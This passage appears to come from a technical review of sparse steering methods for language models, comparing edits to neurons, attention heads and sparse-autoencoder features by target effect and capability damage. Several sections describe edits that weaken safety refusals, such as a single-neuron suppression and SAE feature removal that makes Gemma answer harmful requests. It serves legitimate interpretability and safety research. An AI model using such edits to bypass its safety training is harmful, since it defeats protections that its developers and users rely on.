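| Llama 3 8B, attacks | 14.00 / 68.87 | 14.75 / 60.23 | 0.00 / 12.25 | 8.25 / 63.64 | 1.25 / 60.31 | 1.00 / 65.31 |
| Qwen3 4B, attacks | 15.50 / 74.48 | 14.00 / 65.06 | 0.00 / 13.88 | 16.75 / 74.28 | 1.50 / 71.55 | 1.75 / 73.37 |
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 37.33 / 36.48 | 34.50 / 35.43 | 21.50 / 35.22 | 32.33 / 34.89 | 17.00 / 36.15 | 16.50 / 37.89 |
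| Qwen3 4B, toxicity | 19.17 / 74.48 | 19.50 / 75.04 | 10.83 / 73.00 | 16.83 / 75.28 | 4.33 / 72.77 | 1.00 / 74.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 17.75 / 73.07 | 14.75 / 70.57 | 17.00 / 72.54 | 0.25 / 55.65 | 3.25 / 68.77 | 0.75 / 73.01 |
| Qwen3 4B, hallucination | 32.50 / 74.79 | 31.00 / 75.03 | 31.00 / 72.40 | 28.50 / 74.12 | 30.00 / 74.39 | 29.75 / 74.90 |

Changing only a few neurons doesn't guarantee low damage elsewhere. In the hallucination results for Llama 3.1 8B, weakening 68 neurons nearly eliminated false answers but lowered capability by 17.4 points. CANS changed far more neurons, reduced false answers almost as much, and lowered capability by only 0.06 points.

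But each method's results come from the setting that reduced the undesired behaviour most, regardless of the effect on capability. H-Neurons might have kept much more capability if the researchers had weakened the same neurons less and accepted, say, 3% false answers. AurA is an extreme case. It stopped every attack, but with capability at 12% to 14%, the edited models could do very little of anything, harmful or not. When used to reduce toxicity, the purpose it was designed for, AurA lowered capability by only about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

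Small differences in capability are mostly noise. The three tests have about 1,650 questions in total, so the margin of error is probably about a point either way, as in Raj's study. CAA's gains of 0.2 and 0.6 points on Qwen3 are well within this margin, but its losses of 8.6 and 9.4 points in the attack tests are not. Those losses brought little benefit, since attacks became slightly more common in Llama 3 and only slightly less common in Qwen3. CANS therefore beat a dense vector that barely worked, so the table is a weak test of dense steering in general.

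The comparison with the top neurons by gradient is much more informative, because the two methods happen to have nearly equal target effects in four rows. Against attacks, CANS lost 3.6 points in Llama 3 and 1.1 in Qwen3, while the smaller gradient-based set lost 8.6 and 2.9. For toxicity in Llama 2, CANS gained 1.4 points and the smaller set lost 0.3. For hallucination in Qwen3, CANS gained 0.1 and the smaller set lost 0.4, but neither changed the target much. Even this comparison doesn't isolate sparsity, because CANS changes more neurons and also takes damage into account. Applying its weights to only 8,000 neurons would show which difference matters more.

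Using CANS at a lower strength reduces the damage only a little. On Qwen3, raising a small damage budget to about 80 times its size cut successful attacks from 10% to 1.75% and lowered capability by 0.68 points. Wu and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B against hallucination, toxicity and attacks in turn, and CANS reduced capability less in total than fine-tuning did.

### One neuron as a dial

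The smallest edit in this literature changes a single neuron. In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) edited one neuron to control whether a model leans towards buying or selling shares. They gave five open models equal amounts of good and bad news about each of 427 companies and asked whether to buy or sell. Their bias score is the number of "buy" answers minus the number of "sell" answers, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 (always sell) to 1 (always buy).

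The researchers used gradients to find neurons that affect the choice between "buy" and "sell". For each candidate, they used half the companies to calculate how much to add to its activation to reach various bias scores. They then tested these amounts on the other half and kept the neuron with the smallest error. In Qwen3 8B, adding −11.44 to one neuron at every token moved the score from 0.575 to −0.010. In four of the five models, editing one neuron could move the score over nearly the whole range. The models still responded to the evidence after the edit. When the researchers varied the mix of good and bad news, the edit shifted the point at which a model switched from selling to buying, but barely changed how sharply it switched.

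This study comes closer than the others to a matched comparison. Park and colleagues separately calibrated the neuron edit, CAA and RepE, another dense method that here adds directions at many layers. They tested each model on seven benchmarks at three calibrated settings, for 105 comparisons per method. After correcting for multiple tests, they found no significant losses from the neuron edit, four from CAA and two from RepE.

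The difference favours the neuron edit but is small. If each of four losses were equally likely to come from the neuron edit or CAA, all four would come from CAA about one time in 16. In 14 of the neuron edit's 105 comparisons, the model was already neutral and the researchers changed nothing. The count also doesn't measure the size of the losses, which were at most 1.6 points for the neuron edit.

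Adding a constant to one neuron at every token amounts to adding a steering vector, so the study compares dense vectors with one another. One came from searching the neurons' output vectors and checking the result on new companies, while the others came from differences between activations. If the single neuron really does less damage, this may be because a neuron's output vector is a natural direction for the model, or because this vector was chosen more carefully.

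The target was also unusually easy, because the model had to choose between two words. When Qwen3 8B had to search through earnings calls and write a short memo, the neutral setting became −34.42, three times as large. At that setting, the share of the model's searches that looked for bad news was 88% higher than in the unedited model. An investor might want this change, but testing only the final decision would not reveal it.

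### Adjusting neurons to each question

Strengthening a fixed set of neurons may help with some questions and hurt with others. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on MMLU-Pro with a small Qwen model. For each subject, they strengthened the 500 most active neurons per layer in the 21 layers where this had helped on separate questions. Average accuracy rose from 31.6% to 32.9%, with a gain of 5.3 points in chemistry and a loss of 5.0 in philosophy. The philosophy loss could be chance, since it amounts to about five answers out of about 100.

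Q-NeuS is a small network that takes the activations at the end of the question as input and sets how much to strengthen each feed-forward neuron. It is trained by trying several edits on each question and rewarding those that make the correct answer more likely, with a penalty for strong edits. Training uses only selected neurons, but the trained network can adjust all of them, so the final edit isn't sparse.

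Q-NeuS improved MMLU-Pro accuracy in all seven models tested, by 1.1 to 6.9 points. Pan and colleagues tested the same edits on seven other benchmarks without further training. Of the 49 scores, 35 improved, 4 stayed the same and 10 got worse. The smallest model lost 2.3 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, so an edit trained to improve knowledge can make a model slightly worse at arithmetic.

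### Units a model can't do without

Changing any of a few critical units ruins the model, whatever the edit was meant to change. Yu, Wang and colleagues reported the most extreme case in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024). Removing a single weight could raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce benchmark accuracy to the level of guessing. The weight produces a very large activation that the rest of the model depends on. In 2025, Qin and colleagues found similar collapses after setting three to five units to zero.

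This is a serious risk for methods that rank units by how active they are, because such a ranking selects units with exceptionally large activations. AUSteer's counting rule ignores the size of activations, so it neither favors nor excludes these units. CANS should change them very little, since it divides by an estimate of how much each neuron affects ordinary text.

Other critical units affect only one ability, and a test of general competence could miss them. Park and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which suppressing a single neuron bypassed a model's safety training. A model edited this way might still answer ordinary chemistry questions well, but also answer dangerous ones it would have refused before.

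An engineer who plans to edit only ten neurons can switch each one off separately and check both perplexity and refusals. The engineer should also test the full edit, because the damage can jump suddenly as more units change. Qin and colleagues saw such a jump when they asked for the capital of France.

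## Changing selected attention heads

Attention heads are larger than neurons but much smaller than layers. Adding vectors to ten of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B is a sparse edit when counted in heads, but it usually changes all 128 coordinates of each edited head's output. Adding a constant to one neuron moves the residual stream along a single line, adding a vector to one head can move it within a space of up to 128 dimensions, and a steering vector can move it in any direction.

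### Probing every head for truthfulness

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced a method (ITI) for making a model repeat fewer misconceptions. They paired the 817 questions in TruthfulQA with true and false answers to make 5,918 question-answer pairs. They then ran LLaMA 7B on each pair and recorded every attention head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the answer is true. Many probes did no better than chance on new pairs, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

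ITI selects the heads with the most accurate probes. It adds $\alpha\,\sigma_h\,\boldsymbol{\theta}_h$ to the output of each selected head $h$, where $\boldsymbol{\theta}_h$ is the unit vector pointing from the head's mean output on false answers to its mean output on true ones, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the outputs along that vector. Scaling by $\sigma_h$ allows the same strength $\alpha$ to be used for heads with very different activations. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and $\alpha = 15$, which shifts each head's output by 15 standard deviations along $\boldsymbol{\theta}_h$, far outside its usual range.

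Because the output matrices are linear, the shifts within a layer $\ell$ add up to one fixed vector in the residual stream:

$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \alpha \sum_{h \in S_\ell} \sigma_h\, \boldsymbol{\theta}_h W_{O,h},$$

where $S_\ell$ is the set of selected heads in that layer. ITI is therefore a set of ordinary steering vectors, one for each layer with a selected head, and an engineer can store them in the weights as bias terms.

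The table shows the effect on LLaMA 7B and on two chat models built from it. The score multiplies the rate of true answers by the rate of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always declining to comment. Cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) and KL divergence are measured on ordinary web text.

| Model | Score before and after, % | Cross-entropy before and after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
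| LLaMA 7B | 30.5, 43.5 | 2.16, 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | 32.5, 65.1 | 2.56, 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 51.5, 74.0 | 2.63, 3.36 | 1.41 |

Perplexity rose by 43% in Alpaca and doubled in Vicuna, though Li and colleagues call the side effects for these chat models relatively small. LLaMA 7B improved on tests of knowledge, with accuracy rising from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU and slightly on two sets of factual questions. A model scores well on these tests by choosing the true answer, as on TruthfulQA, so the gains may reflect the edit's intended effect carrying over more than an absence of damage.

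Sun and colleagues found much larger losses when they used ITI to make Llama 2 7B Chat refuse disguised harmful requests. At $\alpha = 5$, editing 96 heads raised refusals from 50% to 71% and lowered average accuracy on mathematics, code and common sense from 35.5% to 27.2%. With 192 heads, refusals reached 82% but accuracy fell to 9.0%. They didn't test strengths below 5, so a weaker edit to 192 heads might have reduced accuracy less.

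### Selected heads against all heads

Li and colleagues also tested whether selecting heads was worthwhile, and gave each version of the edit its own best strength.

| Edit to LLaMA 7B | Strength | Score, % | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 2.16 | 0 |
| All heads | 5 | 35.4 | 2.19 | 0.08 |
| Selected heads | 20 | 42.3 | 2.41 | 0.27 |

They concluded that sparsity is important. Their result supports this for the target effect, since the edit to all heads didn't match the selected heads' score at any strength they tried. It is much weaker evidence about side effects, because the edit to all heads had less than half the effect and less than a third of the KL divergence. If the gain grew in proportion to strength and the divergence with the square of strength, an all-heads edit strong enough to match the selected heads would have had a divergence of about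 0.46. That estimate favours selecting heads, but it extrapolates to a score the all-heads edit never reached. Spreading the edit over an equal number of single coordinates, chosen from all heads, was far more damaging, with a divergence of 1.95.

### Training the shifts

Unlike ITI, *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) trains the vectors it adds. It first trains a vector of scaling factors for every head on the task, with a penalty that keeps most of the factors small. It then selects the heads with the largest factors, discards the factors, and trains one offset vector for each selected head. The final model adds these offsets at every token. For 96 selected heads in Llama 2 7B, the offsets contain about 12,000 trained numbers in total.

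Yin and colleagues also trained offsets for heads selected in other ways, to separate the effect of the choice of heads from that of the choice of vectors. The table shows accuracy averaged over three models and three tasks: TruthfulQA, working out family relationships, and reasoning from a made-up fact in the prompt. Every edit changes 3% of the heads.

| Heads | Vectors | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
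| No edit | – | 38.5 |
| Chosen by ITI's probes | mean differences (ITI) | 47.6 |
| Random | trained | 69.4 |
| Chosen by ITI's probes | trained | 71.9 |
| Chosen by scaling factors | trained (LoFiT) | 73.4 |

Training the vectors matters far more than choosing the heads. Trained vectors at random heads beat ITI by 21.8 points, and using the heads LoFiT selects added only 4.0 more. The choice of heads matters more for some tasks, such as TruthfulQA, where using heads selected for a different task lowered performance by as much as 10 points.

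Those figures all measure the intended effect. To measure side effects, Yin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA and then tested it on other questions. RED, one of their baselines, trains scales and offsets in every layer without selecting any part of the model.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 33.7 | 76.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 |
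| ITI | 40.0 | 72.7 | 60.6 | 37.3 |
| RED | 54.0 | 74.9 | 63.3 | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 51.3 | 73.5 | 62.0 | 41.0 |
| LoFiT | 54.5 | 76.7 | 64.4 | 40.5 |

LoFiT and RED have almost the same target effect, so comparing them is close to a matched comparison. LoFiT kept 5.1 points more on MMLU and was the only method with no loss on any of the three other tests. But all of them use short factual questions, and the experiment covers one model and one training task. ITI had a much smaller target effect than LoFiT and still did more damage, so editing only a few heads doesn't by itself protect other abilities.

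### What a head encodes and what it causes

A probe detects what a head encodes, but the head may still have little influence on the answer, because later layers may not use that information or may get it from elsewhere. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, October 2026) proposed choosing heads by their predicted effect on the output instead.

COMPASS asks a model for direct answers to mathematics problems and grades them. As in ITI, each head gets a direction $\boldsymbol{\theta}_h$, here from its mean output before wrong answers to its mean output before right ones. COMPASS then compares the first tokens of right and wrong answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, right answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the two distributions of first tokens and $W_U$ is the model's final matrix, a head's score is

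$$s_h = \boldsymbol{\delta}_h \cdot W_U^\top (p_+ - p_-), \qquad \boldsymbol{\delta}_h = \sigma_h\, \boldsymbol{\theta}_h W_{O,h}.$$

The score is high if shifting the head pushes the model directly towards the first tokens of correct answers. The score doesn't include anything later layers do to the shift, so Dutta and colleagues use it only on heads near the end of the network, and pick eight of them.

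The table gives accuracy in percent for edits to eight heads.

| Model and test | No edit | Heads chosen by probe (ITI) | Heads chosen by effect (COMPASS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B, GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B, MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

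The comparison exaggerates the weakness of probes. Dutta and colleagues tried ITI only at strengths from 8 to 32. A strength of zero would leave accuracy unchanged, so the losses show that these strengths were too high for the heads the probes picked. Yin and colleagues' results also suggest that probes can find useful heads if the engineer trains the vectors. Better evidence for the causal criterion comes from a control on MATH-500 with Llama, in which changing the COMPASS heads raised accuracy by 4.2 points, while changing random heads at the same strength and in the same part of the network raised it by 0.3. On GSM8K, changing a single head raised accuracy by about 10 points.

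The edit seems to work by making the model begin a short derivation instead of stating an answer at once. It also helped on two mathematics tests that weren't used to choose the heads. Dutta and colleagues didn't test whether the edit harms translation, refusals or anything else outside mathematics. The score doesn't rule out such harm, because a head that strongly affects the first token of a solution may also strongly affect the first token of other answers.

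### Three heads for style

In *Steering at the Source*, the most detailed study of side effects, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards or away from six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and defeatism. For each trait, they computed a difference vector at every point in the network by comparing activations under system prompts that encouraged the trait with activations under prompts that discouraged it.

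They first looked for the layer where the trait emerges. In the residual stream, the difference vector turned sharply after the attention block of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, then kept nearly the same direction to the end. They then measured how much each head in that block contributes. If $\mathbf{d}_h$ is the difference vector for what head $h$ adds to the stream, its score is

$$s_h = \mathbf{d}_h \cdot \sum_{k} \mathbf{d}_k.$$

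The scores add up to the squared length of the block's whole difference vector, so each score is that head's share of the total. In each model, the same three heads had high scores for nearly every trait, though hallucination in Qwen involved three others in layer 19.

This score measures a head's output, so Izawa and colleagues tested separately whether high-scoring heads cause the trait. In Qwen, they set these heads to zero, starting with those in layer 20, while prompting the model to show a trait. This weakened the trait sharply, whereas removing random heads had little effect. Coherence and MMLU scores held steady, and removing the layer 20 heads didn't lower the IFEval score.

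They then compared steering at the three heads with steering elsewhere, at a range of strengths. A language model scored trait strength and coherence from 0 to 100. For each place, they found the greatest trait strength the edit could produce while keeping coherence at or above a given level. They averaged these results over coherence levels from 80 up to the highest that every place could reach. The table shows some of these averages. In the last column, where the aim was to suppress humour, a higher number means less humour.

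| Where the edit acts | Qwen, more humour | Llama, more defeatism | Llama, more hallucination | Llama, less humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after the feed-forward block | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 | 40.7 |
| Stream after the attention block | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 | 94.0 |
| Attention block's output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 | 89.1 |
| Three style heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 | 100.0 |

The style heads came first in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The tests hold coherence to the same minimum and compare how much of the trait each edit achieves, which is a fair way to choose an edit if coherence is the main concern. They don't show how much coherence each edit would lose for the same amount of humour, and the curves sometimes cross.

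Izawa and colleagues suggest that steering the stream amplifies unrelated information from earlier layers. Their results fit this explanation, but adding a vector to the attention block's output, or to three heads inside it, has the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the stream just after the block. The last three rows therefore differ only in which dense vector is added at that point. The vector built from three heads probably does better because it leaves out more of the changes the prompts caused that were unrelated to the trait.

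### Why the usual benchmarks missed the damage

Izawa and colleagues also found that steering the stream could make a model's writing incoherent while changing its MMLU score by no more than 0.5%, for every trait except hallucination. In one example, Qwen had to explain recycling humorously. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 1.5, coherence fell from 78 to 11, while the humour score went from 88 to 87. At a strength of 2, the answer broke down into the word "like" repeated.

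MMLU requires almost no writing, so it couldn't show the collapse. Perplexity, measured by giving the steered text to the unsteered model, missed part of it too, perhaps because repetitive text can score well. IFEval scores fell, but only at steering strengths where coherence had already collapsed. The coherence judge measures the collapse better, and people agreed with it in 92% of comparisons. But each comparison paired an answer scoring above 80 with one scoring between 10 and 30, so the agreement is little evidence that the judge is reliable on smaller differences.

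Steering the heads preserved MMLU and IFEval scores best when the aim was to suppress a trait. When the aim was to amplify a harmful trait, steering the residual stream sometimes preserved those scores better, though it usually raised perplexity more. Which edit is better could therefore depend on which side effect matters most.

### Behaviours that depend on more than a few heads

In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, Izawa and colleagues found influential heads in several layers instead of one. They suggest that bigger models spread such functions more widely, but the architectures also differ, so size may not be the reason.

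The behaviour matters as well. Sun and colleagues' method, Steer2Edit, decides how much to change each head and each neuron from the cosine $g$ between its average output and a steering vector:

$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\, \frac{\max(|g| - \rho\beta,\ 0)}{\rho\,(1 - \beta)},$$

where $\rho$ limits the total change and $\beta$ controls sparsity. With $\rho = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a head with a cosine of 0.3 gets a strength of 1, one with −0.3 gets −1, and one with 0.1 stays as it was.

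Steer2Edit's best settings for refusals and truthfulness changed mainly a small number of heads. Its best settings for shortening a model's reasoning changed neurons across many layers, and raising the limit for heads alone had little effect. On refusals, Steer2Edit reached 88% and ITI reached 71%, with nearly equal damage to the other tasks (accuracy was 28.0% and 27.2%, respectively). But Steer2Edit could also change neurons and set a separate strength for every component, so its advantage may not come from a better choice of heads.

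## Sparse-autoencoder features compared with dense directions

Many neurons and attention heads serve several purposes at once, so researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features that are easier to tell apart. The hypothesis is that SAE features are cleaner than neurons, so editing a few of them should change a behaviour with less damage than using a dense vector. There is some evidence that the features are cleaner, but much less evidence that editing them reduces the damage.

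### Suppressing a concept with features and with coordinates

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features with the coordinates of a layer's hidden state, which they call neurons. For each concept in a labelled dataset, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then measured how much the lists overlapped. For four parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was about 38% for coordinates and 18% for features from a dictionary of about 16,000.

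They also suppressed one concept at a time and checked the effect on the others. If $f_c(x)$ is how often a unit has activation $x$ on texts with concept $c$, their method multiplies activations in the target concept's usual range by

$$1 - \frac{f_c(x)}{\sum_m f_m(x)}.$$

This halves a value that is equally typical of the target and one other concept and removes a value that occurs only with the target. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B and a dictionary of about 65,000 features. Selectivity is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts.

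| Dataset | Selectivity, coordinates | Selectivity, features | Rise in perplexity, coordinates | Rise in perplexity, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| News topics | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Emotions | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Encyclopaedia categories | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Named entities | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

In four of the five datasets, editing features was both more selective and less disruptive than editing coordinates, so the comparison doesn't depend on how the edits are matched. But the advantage depended on gentle edits. Across several dictionaries, features beat coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons with gentle edits, but in only 19 of 40 when Fereidouni and colleagues set the units to zero.

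Hidden-state coordinates are a weak baseline for sparse-autoencoder features, because the residual stream has no privileged basis. Feed-forward neurons or a dense direction would have been a stronger baseline.

### Moving Paris to Asia

A cleaner unit should also let an engineer change one fact about an entity without changing the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama 2 7B. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French.

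The edit copies part of the activations from a text about Tokyo. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector for Paris and $\mathbf{x}_s$ the vector for Tokyo, the edited vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + P(\mathbf{x}_s - \mathbf{x}).$$

If the edit copies selected coordinates, $P$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for those coordinates and zeros elsewhere. Distributed alignment search (DAS) lets $P$ project onto any subspace and learns that subspace from examples of the desired change. With an SAE, the engineer instead swaps the values of selected features and decodes the result.

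Huang and colleagues score an edit on two things. Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to Tokyo's. Iso is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The final score is

$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso}\right).$$

An edit that does nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1. One that completely replaces Paris with Tokyo has a Cause of 1 and an Iso near 0. Both average about 0.5, so an edit must score well above that to show that it separates the attributes. A perfect score may be impossible, since a city's country determines its continent.

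The benchmark includes 3,552 cities and 928 Nobel laureates, and holds back some entities or prompts for testing. The most effective method was a version of DAS trained for Cause and Iso together. Huang and colleagues also trained a mask over single coordinates for both goals, and it did worse, so the training goals can't fully explain DAS's lead. Its freedom to use any subspace also helps.

The SAE had two disadvantages in this test. Huang and colleagues chose its features with a classifier that predicts the attribute, but a feature can help predict the attribute without affecting the answer. An SAE also reconstructs the activation vector imperfectly, so passing a vector through it already makes a small unintended edit. *SAEBench* (2025) removes the first disadvantage by training a mask to select which features to copy. It averages the same two kinds of score.

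Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on four tasks in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The tasks range in size from 260 questions about the colours of objects to about 75,000 sums. The test starts from a simple causal description of how a model might do a task. One variable in the description could be the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. If the right answer is D in one prompt and B in another, copying this variable from the second prompt to the first should make the model answer B. An edit scores well if the model's answers change as the description predicts.

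DAS did best here too, and SAE features were no better than plain coordinates. The targets differ from those in Fereidouni and colleagues' study, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, and may capture the topic of a text better than it captures an intermediate step in a calculation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear functions made substantial improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark. The best unit for some variables may therefore not be a direction.

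### One feature against one dense vector

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAE features with dense steering on open-ended writing. They took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and steered the models to include each concept in their answers. The SAE edit adds the direction of the feature whose label supplied the concept, while DiffMean adds a dense difference-of-means vector computed from 144 examples.

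Both edits add one fixed vector at the same layer, and Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept and method. The edits therefore have the same surface and rank, so the result depends on which vector is better. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 2. Each answer's score is the harmonic mean of its ratings for concept, relevance and fluency.

| Method | Average score |
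|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a single trained direction | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 |

DiffMean beat the labelled SAE feature, but both did badly. Each rating is 0, 1 or 2, so an answer's overall score is either zero or at least 1. The SAE features' average of 0.165 therefore means that at most 17% of the answers steered with them scored above zero. For DiffMean, the maximum is 24%. ReFT-r1 did far better with a single direction because Wu and colleagues trained it for the task. Similarly, in the LoFiT experiments, training the vectors mattered more than choosing the heads.

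Poor feature labels explain some of the SAE's result. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels often describe particular words and miss broader concepts. Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the AUROC for detecting the concept from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to give SAEs a fairer test. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept up to 50 of the best matches, and chose a separate strength for each feature. In several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

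This shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that they match LoRA, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's own list of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, which suggests that they were easier. And an engineer who wants to reduce flattery can't switch to another concept just because the dictionary has a better feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and doubt that it is useful in production.

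### Equal effect, equal size and equal surface

AxBench combines the target effect and the damage in one score. In July 2026, Luo and colleagues published an evaluation that separates them, using refusal as the target behaviour. On Gemma-2-9B, they compared dense steering with removing SAE features at one layer. The target effect was the share of 960 harmful requests, all normally refused, that got a harmful and coherent answer. They measured damage mainly with 3,000 MMLU questions and 600 GSM8K questions.

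In one comparison, an SAE edit and a dense edit were first matched on target effect, with the dense vector applied at every layer. At three levels, their effects differed by at most 0.015, and no difference was distinguishable from zero. At a moderate strength, the SAE edit scored 0.6 points higher than the dense edit on MMLU and 2.0 points higher on GSM8K. At a greater strength, it scored 2.2 points lower on MMLU and 4.7 points lower on GSM8K. SAE features therefore had no consistent advantage in limiting damage.

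SAE edits looked better when Luo and colleagues matched the total size of the edits instead. At relative sizes of about 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, the SAE edit's target effect was higher by 0.094, 0.104 and 0.066. It did no measurable extra damage at the two smaller sizes, but at the largest, the edited model scored 3.4 points lower on MMLU and 9.0 points lower on GSM8K.

But the dense edit was spread over every layer, so each layer received only a small part of it. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with dense steering at the SAE's layer only. They also tested the dense vector after projecting it onto the span of the edited features' directions. The table gives the target effects.

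| Relative size | SAE features | Dense, same layer | Dense, same layer and subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.135 | 0.170 | 0.142 |
| 0.20 | 0.163 | 0.221 | 0.200 |
| 0.31 | 0.209 | 0.496 | 0.414 |

The SAE edit now had a smaller effect than same-layer steering, by 0.034, 0.058 and 0.286. Its effect was also smaller than the projected vector's, although the smallest of those gaps could be due to chance. At the largest size, the SAE edit had less than half the effect of same-layer steering and did more damage, scoring 12.2 points lower on GSM8K and 2.0 points lower on MMLU.

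The third column of results helps explain why. The projected vector kept 68%, 75% and 84% of the dense vector's length at the three sizes, so the features' subspace contained most of the dense vector. At the largest size, restricting the dense vector to this subspace lowered its effect by about 0.08, and removing features instead lowered the effect by another 0.20. Most of the loss therefore came from how the SAE edit moved the activations within the subspace. Removing a feature changes the activations in proportion to how active the feature is, which need not be the best proportion for changing the behaviour.

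The effective SAE edits removed hundreds of features from a dictionary of about 16,000, and no single feature that Luo and colleagues tested raised the target effect above 0.04.

As a control, removing 1,600 randomly chosen features barely changed the target behaviour but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 0.700 to 0.383. MMLU accuracy fell only from 0.692 to 0.681, so a knowledge test alone would not have revealed the damage. Removing the same number of features related to the target lowered GSM8K accuracy only to 0.657, so the damage can depend heavily on which features are removed.

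### What the coherence check and the second judge caught

The coherence check stops garbled answers from counting as successes. It measures an answer's length, variety of words, share of letters and repeated phrases. When Luo and colleagues removed 3,200 features, only 31% of the answers passed. A person read 30 answers from this edit that the judge had labelled unsafe but the check had rejected, and found all 30 degenerate. Of 30 answers from the 1,600-feature edit that the judge had labelled unsafe and the check had accepted, 25 were actually harmful.

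The first judge, Llama Guard, checks whether a text is unsafe, while the second, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, checks whether the answer does what the request asked for. On Gemma-2-9B, same-layer steering also had the larger effect under the second judge, at 0.382 against 0.145 for the largest edits.

On Gemma-2-2B, the judges disagreed about the SAE edits. For the largest edit, the first judge put the target effect at 0.477 and the second put it at 0.008. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.01 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. For dense steering, they put the target effect at 0.423 and 0.363. The answers the model gave under the SAE edits passed the coherence check and sounded unsafe, but hardly any did what the request asked.

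The 2B model also lost much of its ability. At equal size, the SAE edits led to scores 12 to 19 points lower on MMLU and 44 to 50 points lower on GSM8K than all-layer steering did. A method that works on a 9B model can therefore fail badly on a smaller one.

### Results that lack a same-layer test

SAE features did much better on two other models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE edit's target effect was 0.30 to 0.38 higher than that of all-layer steering at equal size. The SAE edit did no measurable extra damage except at the largest size, where the GSM8K score was 6.2 points lower. The second judge largely agreed about the target effect. The target effect of all-layer steering never rose above 0.057, even at more than twice the size of the largest SAE edit.

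On Gemma-2-27B, one SAE edit with a relative size of 0.28 reached a target effect of 0.752, and 98% of the edited model's answers were coherent. The weakest all-layer edit was more than twice as large, at 0.60, but reached a target effect of only 0.433, with 88% of answers coherent. Luo and colleagues didn't compare how much the edits damaged the model's mathematics or knowledge, because they ran it in a compressed form that was poor at both even before editing.

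These are large advantages, but Luo and colleagues did not test same-layer steering on either model. On Gemma-2-9B, switching to same-layer steering turned an SAE advantage into a disadvantage. The same could happen on these two models, or their advantages could hold up.

### Strengthening refusal

Luo and colleagues also tested edits that make Gemma-2-9B refuse more often, which is the more likely goal for a company. Before editing, the model complied with 91% of a set of harmful requests. At equal size, strengthening SAE features reduced compliance more than adding a dense vector did, but it damaged reasoning severely. Two of their edits had nearly equal effects and allow a better comparison.

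| Edit | Relative size | Harmful requests answered | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.908 | 0.700 | 0.692 |
| Dense vector | 0.42 | 0.181 | 0.677 | 0.678 |
| SAE features | 0.24 | 0.173 | 0.513 | 0.633 |

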